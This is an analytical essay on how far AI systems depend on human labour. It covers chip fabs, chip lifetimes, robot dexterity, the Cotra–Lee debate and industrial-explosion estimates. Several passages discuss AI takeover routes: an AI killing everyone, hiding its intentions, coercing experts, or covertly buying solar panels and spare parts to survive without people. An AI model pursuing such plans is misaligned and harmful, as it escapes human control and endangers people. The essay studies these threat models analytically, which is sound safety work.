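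The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, in factories known as fabs, and had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. It prints the finest patterns on its chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML had more than 40,000 employees in 2024, some of whom maintain the machines at customers' fabs, and it buys parts from many other firms. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that even a superintelligent AI could not design its way around this monopoly, the cost of fabs and the unwritten knowledge of their staff.

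Fabs make chips on wafers, thin discs that other companies slice from a single crystal of silicon. They grow the crystal from very pure silicon melted in a crucible of very pure quartz. Much of that quartz comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped work there in September 2024, but chip production continued because manufacturers had stocks and the mines soon reopened. An AI without people could also rely on stocks until they ran out.

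Goods travel between these steps by truck, ship and aircraft. About 1.9 million seafarers crewed the world's merchant ships in 2021, and they relied on dockers, refineries and shipyards. The chain has no clear end, because the miners need explosives and tyres, and the tyre factory needs electricity.

*The Silicon Leash* adds customers to the list of things an AI would need. If AI replaces office workers first, dnhkng argues, mass unemployment will cause demand to collapse, and chipmakers won't be able to pay for their next factory. This could matter while people still own the factories and expect a profit, but it would matter much less to an AI that already controlled them, since it could order chips to be made without selling anything.

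### Would killing everyone be suicide?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that, because of this dependence, both sides can lose. If everybody died tomorrow, nobody would operate the power stations or make new parts when the old ones broke. The AI's chips, which AI Impacts expects to last about five to seven years, would fail and not be replaced. An AI that killed everyone in conditions like today's would probably doom itself.

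*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains that Yudkowsky's scenario largely depends on nanotechnology beyond what exists today, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and could replace human industry. The post drops the nanotechnology and still concludes that an AI would need robots and fully automated factories before it could rule a world without people. It names chip fabs as the main difficulty. People who fear extinction and people who doubt it mostly agree that this infrastructure is necessary, but they differ over how an AI might acquire it.

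AI Impacts considers four ways an AI might overcome its lack of practical skills. One is to work out the skills on its own. AI Impacts accepts that this might succeed, but says the AI couldn't be sure until it had tried the skills in practice, and would be risking its future on them in the meantime. Better robot hands would reduce the risk without removing it, because most people have good hands and still find a skilled trade hard to learn.

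The same post appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). One reader there doubted that people have any knowledge a future AI couldn't recover if its senses and hands were as good as ours. That may be right, but recovering the knowledge would take time, and an AI that had already killed the power workers might not have enough.

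An AI could practise first. AI Impacts replies that people would notice, because an AI can hide its intentions much more easily than it can hide a chip factory or a private power grid. That is right about a secret project, but it is the weakest of the four answers because it barely addresses commercial projects. If companies asked an AI to run chip factories and power stations, it would learn the work in full view, with its owners' encouragement. Cotra reports that people are already trying hard to automate the physical side of AI production along with the software.

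The AI also wouldn't have to do the work itself if it could enslave or persuade people with the right skills until it had learned those skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard, since the AI would need cooperation from all the relevant experts, who live all over the world and have different beliefs. The AI would also have to keep them alive. One LessWrong reader expected that even a greedy AI would find it most efficient to keep a number of people around, possibly for generations. In that case, the AI would take over with human help, without causing human extinction or becoming self-sufficient.

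Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that an AI with long-term goals would need to survive, and one without them would have less reason to seize resources.

That reply covers only an AI that thinks its plans through. AI Impacts itself notes that some people commit murder and then suicide. Another LessWrong reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone told in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor plays the villain well enough to take over a large share of the world's computers and power, and finds out only when it needs maintenance that nobody is left to do it. It would eventually break down, but too late to save the people it had killed.

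Several readers instead questioned the premise that an AI would kill everyone while it still depended on them. An AI capable of killing everyone at once, they said, would surely have noticed that it needed electricity and would have secured its independence first. This objection doesn't dispute the physical argument that an AI needs people to keep it running, but it implies that an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to wait until it could do without them. Its dependence would therefore protect people only while it lasted, and only if the AI understood that it depended on them.

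### Living off what people left behind

A reader on the AI Impacts blog agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many. The reader complained that the post overstated the obstacles because it never treated them as a problem the AI would be trying to solve. The reader started from the influence that companies might realistically give an AI in the next decade or two, such as that of a chief financial officer at a medium-sized technology firm. A person in that job could start helping an AI keep running without people by ordering solar panels and a warehouse of spare parts for a remote data centre, which would hardly raise suspicion.

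Others have argued that an AI might need very little preparation, because people would leave so much behind. In their scenario, everyone dies and one AI remains, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots collect another chip and panel, which run a second AI, and the two AIs build a third robot from scavenged parts. Homes and data centres around the world hold vast numbers of usable chips, and solar panels can work for 30 years. The growing population of AIs would be far from running a semiconductor industry, but it would have plenty of time to learn.

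Sceptics reply that equipment decays once supplies stop arriving. The grid would probably fail within days, and generators without maintenance would break within weeks or months. A robot that builds another from car parts wears itself out and produces a worse robot, so each generation might be clumsier than the last. Even an AI with ten thousand good robots might struggle to survive for more than a few years and start making new chips.

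The point about the grid holds for a large data centre but not for a machine with its own solar panel. At least one sceptic has conceded that such an AI could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly. Many household solar systems switch off automatically when the grid fails, but a good electrician could get round that with car batteries and some wire, and presumably so could a clever AI with a capable robot. The point about robots is harder to answer, because the story assumes two machines that can strip a car, rewire a roof and repair each other in the rain, and such machines would meet most of Cotra's definition.

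The salvage story is stronger on chip-making. Industry has kept its supply chain cheap but has had little reason to keep it simple. An electron beam can draw patterns at least as fine as those from ASML's machines, and electron-beam equipment is much easier to build. Chipmakers don't use it for mass production because it is very slow. An AI with no competitors and no deadline could compensate by filling square kilometres of warehouse with these machines. It would still need wafers, chemicals and clean air. But the claim that nobody could design a way around ASML may hold only for companies that have to sell chips at a profit.

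### How long would the chips last?

Part of this disagreement comes down to one number, the average life of a chip. AI Impacts uses five to seven years, and the people who believe in salvage talk of decades. A simple model shows how much hangs on it. Suppose that every working chip has the same chance of failing each year, however old it is, and that nobody makes new ones. If N0 chips work at the start and their mean life is L years, the number still working after t years is

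N(t) = N0 · exp(−t/L).

If chips have a lifetime of L = 6 years, 19% of them remain after t = 10 years (the exponent is −1.67). If L = 25, 67% remain (the exponent is −0.4). Both lifetimes are assumptions. Six years is the middle of the range AI Impacts gives, and 25 is a cautious reading of "decades".

Failure records allow a rough check on how long AI chips last. In 2024 Meta reported on the training of its largest Llama 3 model, which ran on 16,384 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models). Over 54 days, Meta attributed 148 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the memory attached to them. That makes 220 faults in about 2,400 GPU-years of operation, or roughly 9% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the mean life of a GPU would be about 11 years.

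| | L = 6 years | L = 11 years | L = 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working after 5 years | 43% | 63% | 82% |
| Working after 10 years | 19% | 40% | 67% |
| Working after 20 years | 4% | 16% | 45% |
| Working after 30 years | 0.7% | 7% | 30% |
| Time until 1% remain | 28 years | 51 years | 115 years |

Eleven years is probably too low an estimate of how long a chip lasts before it has to be thrown away, because a fault that interrupts a training run does not always destroy the GPU. Meta was also running its chips at full capacity, whereas an AI that could not replace its chips would presumably run them cooler and keep the spares in storage. On the other hand, the estimate assumes a constant failure rate, so it leaves out wear in old age, which can't be measured from 54 days of data on fairly new hardware. Six years looks more like the time after which a company replaces a chip because newer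 ones do more work for the same electricity, and the old chip may still work.

How long an AI could keep running depends as much on the share of today's chips it needs as on how long they last. If it could manage with one chip in a hundred, it would have 28 years before it ran short under the pessimistic assumption that chips last 6 years, and more than a century if they last 25. If it needed half of them, it would have about 4 years in the first case and 17 in the second. Nobody knows what share an AI would need, because that depends on how efficient future AI software becomes.

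Salvage would eventually run out. One sceptic guessed that AI systems would need at least 300 years, and perhaps 3,000, to rebuild an industry from the ruins, because they would have little computing power and people have already used up the most accessible raw materials. If the AI started with 100 million chips, about 600 would still work after 300 years if their average life, L, were 25 years, and none would if L were 6. The salvage argument therefore works only if the AI could start making chips within decades.

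A chip is also useless without other parts. If a server stops when any one part fails, its failure rate is the sum of its parts' failure rates. If, for illustration, a chip lasts 25 years on average, a power supply 10 and a fan 5, the server's yearly failure rate is 1/25 + 1/10 + 1/5 = 0.34. It would last about three years on average, and only 3% of such servers would still run after ten years without repair. Repair could keep servers running much longer, because a broken fan could be replaced with one from a dead server.

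So the robots matter more than the chips. Suppose that the AI begins with the ten thousand robots mentioned above, and that each lasts a year on average without repair (another assumption, though a generous one for a machine working outdoors). The same formula gives fewer than one working robot after ten years. To keep the population steady, the robots must build or repair, on average, at least one robot for each one that fails. If they can do that, the AI has decades to solve the chip problem. If they can't, new chips won't help, because the AI will soon have no robots to install them.

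### How many people does AI depend on today?

All this concerns a world with no people at all. An AI could be much closer to independence than it is today and still need some people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says she doesn't know how many people today's AI systems depend on, but guesses tens of millions.

That guess is in roughly the right range, since the 22.6 million electricity workers alone would make up most of it, without counting miners, chemists, drivers or fab staff. But Cotra asks how many people could "drop dead today" before the AIs noticed, and counting everyone in the chain doesn't tell us that, because many electricity workers could die without any effect on a data centre on another continent. The minimum crew could be far smaller than the workforce. It could also be larger than any list of job titles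 would suggest, because electricians need food, doctors and somebody to train their successors.

No one has mapped the AI production process in enough detail to settle the question. Cotra would like a full survey that records what people do at each step, what machines do, and how many power plants it takes to keep millions of AI systems running. She would then track the number of people over time. Engineering designs for production without people are just as scarce. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for designs that start from explicit assumptions about what AI can do, but Epoch could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. Nobody seems to have done the same for a chip fab, which is the harder problem.

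Even if an AI still needed some people, it would matter how many. Cotra points out that needing a million people is very different from needing a thousand, because an AI might find a thousand who would help it willingly or under threat. An AI that needed tens of millions would have to keep something like a normal economy going, with wages, hospitals and schools. People in that economy could refuse to work, but they would first have to know that their work was supporting the AI.

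Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Cotra also expects a period beforehand when AI systems do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and people still do odd jobs. It would be unclear how hard those people were to replace, even to an AI that wanted to get rid of them. If the AI got rid of them while it still needed them, it would shut down.

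## Can robots do the physical work that AI depends on?

To do without human workers, an AI would need robots to replace them. Cotra and Lee debated how soon such robots might exist in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. Their median forecasts for self-sufficient AI are roughly ten years for Cotra, who works at METR, and fifty for Lee, who has long reported on driverless cars and delivery robots. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving.

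Cotra bases her forecast partly on robots, but she also takes seriously a second route, in which AI systems far more intelligent than people might develop self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, like those in Yudkowsky's scenario. Lee thinks developing such machines could take decades. There is little evidence either way on this second route, but researchers can test robots now.

### Bodies or brains?

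Manufacturers already build thousands of humanoid robots a year, but few of them do useful work. Cotra asks whether the problem is their bodies or their brains. If it is their brains, better software could quickly make the existing robots useful. If it is their bodies, manufacturers would have to redesign and rebuild them. She leans towards brains, and thinks inadequate software also held back driverless cars. Lee expects the bodies to hold robots back for longer.

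The best evidence on this question comes from *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Apple. The team compared three ways of controlling the same standard robot arm, which had three cameras and a simple two-fingered gripper. In one set-up, the general AI model Claude Opus 5.5 moved the arm by writing code, looked at the result and chose the next movement. In the other two, specialist models trained on recorded robot demonstrations controlled the arm. Each model tried each of twelve tasks nine times.

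Opus succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, while the specialist models FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 succeeded in 49 and 30. Only Opus managed to push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula, and it did so every time. In a separate demonstration, a mustard bottle was out of reach, so Opus used a wooden spoon to tip it towards the arm and then picked it up by the cap.

The comparison slightly favors Opus, because it could reset the arm and continue after a collision triggered the safety stop, while a specialist's trial ended there. Without that option, Opus succeeded in 94 trials, still almost twice as many as the better specialist.

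The team also compared general models in simulation on a benchmark of 120 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35% of attempts, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released less than a year later, succeeded in 83% with the same simulated body.

This strongly supports Cotra, at least for work on a table with cups, cubes and fruit. But the system was slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the arm spent 211 of them waiting for the model to reason. Bagherieh and colleagues call such systems "not yet practical", though they expect them to become faster and cheaper.

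Specialist models have done badly in other tests too. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), none of five published models succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and success fell below 20% when something hid or covered the object. Such models also cope worse with a moved camera or a new starting position than with different lighting, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). These look like failures of brains, since moving a camera does nothing to the arm. (The scores themselves are hard to compare, because laboratories use different robots, rooms and rules, a problem that *X2Real* (2026) describes.)

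Reuters interviewed half a dozen executives and researchers for Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). They thought Chinese robots had excellent hardware but weren't intelligent enough for general work. Tang Wenbin, who runs a robotics company, said, "A lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working."

### Hands without a sense of touch

Lee answers by pointing to the human hand, which he calls miraculous. It has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. A robot can dance without these abilities, but to pick up something fragile, it has to apply exactly the right force.

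Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Brooks is a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of humanoids for factories. He was responding to Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. Both companies were copying a method that had worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language models, in which engineers feed a learning system huge amounts of data and let it find the patterns.

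Brooks argues that in all three cases engineers had first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognition, for example, relies on methods that telephone engineers developed to compress a voice while keeping it intelligible. Nobody has developed a comparable technology for recording a touch, storing it and playing it back to someone else. A video shows where the fingers went but not what they felt, so a system that learns from it lacks the data it most needs.

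To show how much dexterity depends on touch, Brooks cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Most industrial robots still use two parallel fingers or a suction cup. Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

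A reader of the essay objected that a machine needn't use the same senses as a person, and suggested infrared, ultrasound and pressure-sensitive materials. Clara Collier, who moderated the *Asterisk* debate, mentioned a similar argument about driverless cars, which make up for weak cameras with radar and lidar (laser distance measurement). Brooks replied that he objected only to learning from ordinary video alone, not to any of those solutions. He still thought profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away, partly because good touch sensing barely exists in laboratories. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who prefer humanoids.

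The Apple experiment doesn't test his prediction, because the model did not learn from video and none of the twelve tasks needed a delicate touch. But it shows that reasoning can sometimes replace the sense of touch. When the arm stopped short of where the model had sent it, the model inferred that a shelf out of the cameras' view was in the way. A heavy drill tended to slip, so the model closed the gripper just below the drill's head, with the head resting on the fingers. Neither method would help a robot find a loose connector inside a dark housing, which an electrician does by feel.

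Some factories have started to use other sensors. The Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi has a humanoid robot that sorts flexible panels. It measures force, so it can change position when a panel catches on something, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta* (2026). Xiaomi claims a 90% success rate.

Lee himself weakened the objection about hands later in the debate, when he said that cheap, reliable humanoids with "crappy hands" could probably do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, for example with bigger knobs. His case then depends more on whether the robots are cheap and reliable.

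### Wear and repair

A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. He thinks a robot that goes back to the factory every week because of a worn elbow motor would never pay for itself. He says matching the body's durability might even require a different kind of technology, much as engineers can build an aeroplane but not a mechanical bird that lands on a branch.

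Lee learned to be cautious from a much simpler machine, Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he went to see the robots at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability, repairs, the human labour behind the robots and thin profits.

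Profits would matter less to an AI that already controlled factories. Until then, companies decide which robots to build, and a robot that works may still be unprofitable to run.

No independent test has measured how long humanoids last at work, so the evidence comes from companies. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a Figure 02 humanoid loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It ran for more than 1,250 hours, or about 26 hours a week, and did a single task in an area prepared for it. These figures don't show how often it needed repairs.

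About a dozen Kuavo humanoids in a Chinese bearing factory worked around 1,000 hours in a year, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Even if each robot worked that long, that is only about half a full-time job. The robots succeeded more than 98% of the time, but needed 35 to 40 seconds for a job that takes a skilled worker about 15. City News Service also says the average time between breakdowns has reached the required standard, but does not give the figure.

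Other humanoids are slower still compared with people. The manufacturer UBTech admits that its Walker S2 achieves only 30% to 50% of a worker's productivity, which is more believable because UBTech is trying to sell these robots. A person also has to change the robot's hands or tools between tasks, as Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. An employee at a training centre that uses UBTech's humanoids put their speed or productivity on simple tasks at only about 20% of a person's, though he thought they might catch up in two or three years (Reuters investigation, via cash.ch's *Tech-Unternehmer*).

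An AI working without people could make up for slow robots by using more of them. Breakdowns are a bigger problem, because the robots would have to repair or replace one another, and nothing in these factories comes close to testing whether they could.

### The last 1%

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gave Lee another reason for caution. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but it proved very hard to predict when the software would get there. The cars work now, but Lee expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless, because Waymo has to build up its fleet and win regulators' approval. The word "driverless" can also be misleading, since Brooks noted in 2025 that people still monitored all such cars, mostly from a distance, and occasionally sent them instructions.

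Xiaomi's factory robot loaded nuts successfully 90.2% of the time over three hours in March 2026, and 98% of the time by July, according to company figures in eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. Human workers manage about 99%. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi did not say how many parts the robot handled in July, how long it ran or how much help it had.

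A simple calculation shows why the last 1% matters so much. Let f be the share of cycles that fail, m the time a person needs to put each failure right, and T the length of a cycle. Each robot then occupies a person for a fraction

f · m / T

of the time. Xiaomi's cycle in March took 76 seconds. If each failure takes someone five minutes (an assumption), the results are as follows.

| Success rate | Failures per robot in eight hours | Robots per person | People on duty for a million robots |
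|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7.6 | 13 | 79,000 |
| 99% | 3.8 | 25 | 39,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.38 | 250 | 3,900 |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 2,500 | 390 |

Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to do the odd jobs around them. In this model, that ratio requires a success rate of about 99.9%. Xiaomi cut its failures almost fivefold in four months, and two more cuts of that size would reach that rate. Expecting those cuts would mean extrapolating from two figures for one workstation, which is the mistake people made with Waymo.

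The table assumes that the person is nearby, but Lee also objects that mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables all happen in scattered places. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. If each failure took an hour, including travel, every number in the last column would be twelve times larger. Lee thinks tens of millions of people is more realistic, because an economy has so many different products and inputs.

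Lee expects companies to keep automating 95% to 99% of a job with cheap specialised machines and to hire a person for the rest. Car factories already work much like this. At Xiaomi's plant in Beijing, more than 700 industrial robots do the welding, riveting and gluing, and 91% of the assembly process is automated, according to cash.ch. The company is still training humanoid robots to handle nuts. Renault has 11,000 conventional robots but calls human dexterity and quick decisions irreplaceable.

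Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remaining tasks at about the same time. She compares them with language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because their training covered all of it. The Apple results give this some support, since the same software controlled single arms, pairs of arms and mobile robots without changes, though the last two only in simulation. China's State Grid will provide a harder test. In April it announced plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to inspect substations and maintain the grid, Khaleej Times reports. Electricians and line workers do this work now, and an AI without people would need robots to do it almost immediately.

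### What chip workers know

Lee's last argument is about tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, and would apply even if robots had bodies as capable as ours. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

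Cotra replied that companies could train AI on this work before anyone vanished, because automating it would be profitable. Alternatively, she said, AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error.

Lee doubted the first answer. He asked whether a fab would run much faster without people, and guessed that machines already do most of the routine work while workers handle exceptions, such as a machine that breaks down on the night shift. Collier and Cotra replied that the shortage of trained people limits how fast companies can build new fabs, particularly in the United States. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. But if the shortage is of expert knowledge, robots that take over routine tasks won't supply it.

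There is now some evidence on the second answer. Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 practise 42 simulated two-armed tasks, with at most 48 attempts at each, and keep notes and code in a folder. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26% to 84%. The team had it practise each task five separate times and tested the most successful run, so a typical run would probably do worse. One task was to place a mahjong tile in a row, and nobody had told the model that the tile must be the right way up. It worked out the rule by comparing pictures of a failed and a successful attempt, then wrote it down.

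Other models could then use the notes. Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, reached 20% after its own practice and 43% with Opus's notes. This is directly relevant to Lee's worry. Human experts often can't explain what they know, so a novice has to spend years beside them, but Opus had already written down what it learned, and any copy could read it.

A chip factory would be a much harder place for an AI to learn than the simulator. In the simulator, the model found out after every attempt whether it had succeeded, and it could start again with nothing lost. A wafer takes months to pass through the factory, a fault may show up only at the end, and a mistake can damage a machine that few people know how to repair. Cotra's second answer is plausible if the AI can practise while the experts are still there, but Lee's story, in which they have already gone, remains a serious problem for it.

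It is unclear how much of a fab runs without staff today. TSMC's large workforce shows that the company still needs many people, but it includes engineers and office staff, so we can't tell from its size how many people a running fab needs. Whoever carries out the survey of AI production that Cotra wants would have to find this out.

### What would change their minds

Both said what they would watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies build. She also wants to know whether the hands are poor because nobody knows how to make good ones or because nobody has found it profitable. If general-purpose robot software stagnated, or if automation didn't spread through chip and power production, she would expect self-sufficient AI to arrive later. Judging by the Apple experiments, the software has not stagnated.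 Nobody seems to have made graphs of progress in hands or in chip-plant automation.

Lee treats humanoid robots as an early warning sign. He would watch their number, their abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role. If cheap, reliable humanoids spread rapidly, even with poor hands, he would conclude that he had been wrong. Cotra thinks the human shape matters less, since specialised machines could also take over the work.

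The number of robots won't show whether they can do the physical work AI depends on if most of them stand idle. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a better measure, which the Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT proposed in October 2026. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by their output as a fraction of a benchmark for the task. A robot that works half as fast as the benchmark would count for half as much. The measure leaves out the hours people spend repairing the robots, which Lee would need to know.

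## How fast could robots build more robots?

An AI would need millions of capable robots to do without people, and those robots would have to make their own replacements. How soon this could happen depends on the robot doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots and the factories that make them would take to double itself. The world's robots most recently took six years to double in number, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Growing from ten thousand robots to ten million would take sixty years at that pace, or ten years if the number doubled every year.

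Robot production could speed up once robots staff the factories, because robots could then build more factories, which would make more and better robots. This accelerating growth is called an industrial explosion, and the robot economy in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, depends on it.

### From human hands to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar wrote the note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and call it rough work. They expect AI to direct human labour first, then robot factories to run without people, and finally nanotechnology to replace ordinary machines.

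In the first stage, workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch them and give advice, while AI also plans whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They allow a factor of 2 for making ordinary workers nearly as productive as the best, 3 for running every firm as well as the top ones, and 2 for office workers who take manual jobs after AI has replaced them. (The product is 12, which they round down.)

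The factor of 3 looks generous. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder, cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces only about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps, since the rest reflects factors such as location, pricing and measurement error. If better management added only a sixth to output, the total gain would be closer to a factor of five than ten. Whatever the size of the gain, an AI at this stage would still depend on people to do nearly all the physical work.

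Robots take over that work in the second stage. One factory would make motors and another would make the machines that wind them, so only the whole collection could reproduce, and no single robot would copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software, and to go more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research, and data about them costs more to collect. Robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling perhaps every one to four years by their estimate, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. And a company that has trained a good model can run millions of copies at once, but building a million humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

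American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. This leaves out the cost of labour, roughly half the total. But factories could run day and night, and better management could get more out of them, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the initial robot doubling time would be a year or less.

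Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so it would pay back a price of $100,000 in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure, and adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their earnings alone would allow.

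A payback time can be shorter than a doubling time, because a robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Doubling the robots in five months would eventually mean doubling the factories in five months too. Davidson and Hadshar correct for this and again get about a year, although their appendix ends more cautiously with "a few years". Their calculation also uses today's wages, which would presumably fall as robots competed for the same work.

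Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar guess, based on how costs have fallen in other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

The third stage is based on the observation that small things are faster to build. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for machines that could rebuild an economy. This is the weakest part of the note, because rats eat food that other organisms have made, while these machines would also have to build heavy industry such as steelworks. Nobody has built machines that come close to doing that and doubling in weeks.

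### Growth without a labour shortage

A robot factory also needs steel and electricity, and the industries that supply them need their own machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) tries to account for the whole chain. Binder works for the funder Coefficient Giving and published this estimate in the magazine AI Frontiers in August.

Binder used input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. For aluminium smelting, they show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder assumed that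 robots and computers replaced the workers, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they put everything they made back into production.

An economy with a single product shows where his answer comes from. Suppose it makes X units a year and uses up a share a of them as inputs, counting the replacement of worn-out machines. Suppose also that it needs b units of buildings and machines for each unit of yearly output. If nobody consumes anything, (1 − a)X units are left over each year, and they pay for (1 − a)X/b of extra yearly output. The growth rate is therefore

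g = (1 − a)/b.

For example, if a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, then g is about 0.71 a year and output doubles in ln 2/g, or roughly one year. If people consume half of what is left over, g halves and doubling takes about two years. Binder gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

The result is so much faster than anything economists are used to because the formula doesn't include workers. A country that doubled its factories today would have nobody to staff the new ones. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces what has worn out.

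*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the full calculation. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times in years, and each row adds one more cost to those above it.

| Costs included | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with normal maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
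| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New plants and machines take time to start work | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume 40% to 50% of the surplus | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. With every cost included, that means one to two years, or three years if factories keep their current hours. His phrase "roughly every year" is fair for an economy that reinvests nearly everything.

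Binder thinks better methods would shorten the doubling time further. Robots need no offices, and in an economy that doubles every year it makes little sense to build a machine that lasts thirty years. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. With such changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, though he says several of the adjustments are uncertain.

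These figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the American economy lacks. Machinery is 1.1% of its output and would have to be 17%. In another part of the series, Binder calculates how long the change would take, starting from the present economy and assuming that robots could already do every job. He measures growth by energy production, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. In his calculations, energy production first doubles after about four to five years. With a half-year delay for new equipment and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

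### Gearboxes and building sites

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière, who work with Epoch AI, start from existing factories and assume that human managers and workers run everything. They estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025.

Building new factories would cause the first delay. In China, a robot factory might take six to nine months to build with unlimited funding. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after groundbreaking. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more, although converting an old car plant can take less than a year.

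A delay matters more when growth is fast, because the economy has already outgrown a factory by the time it opens. If new capital starts work d years after somebody pays for it, the growth rate in the one-product economy solves

g · exp(g · d) = (1 − a)/b.

Builders pay for a factory gradually, so d is roughly half the construction time. Eight months of construction lengthens the one-year doubling time to about 1.2 years, and two years lengthens it to about 1.5. Slow construction would noticeably delay an industrial explosion, but would not prevent one on its own.

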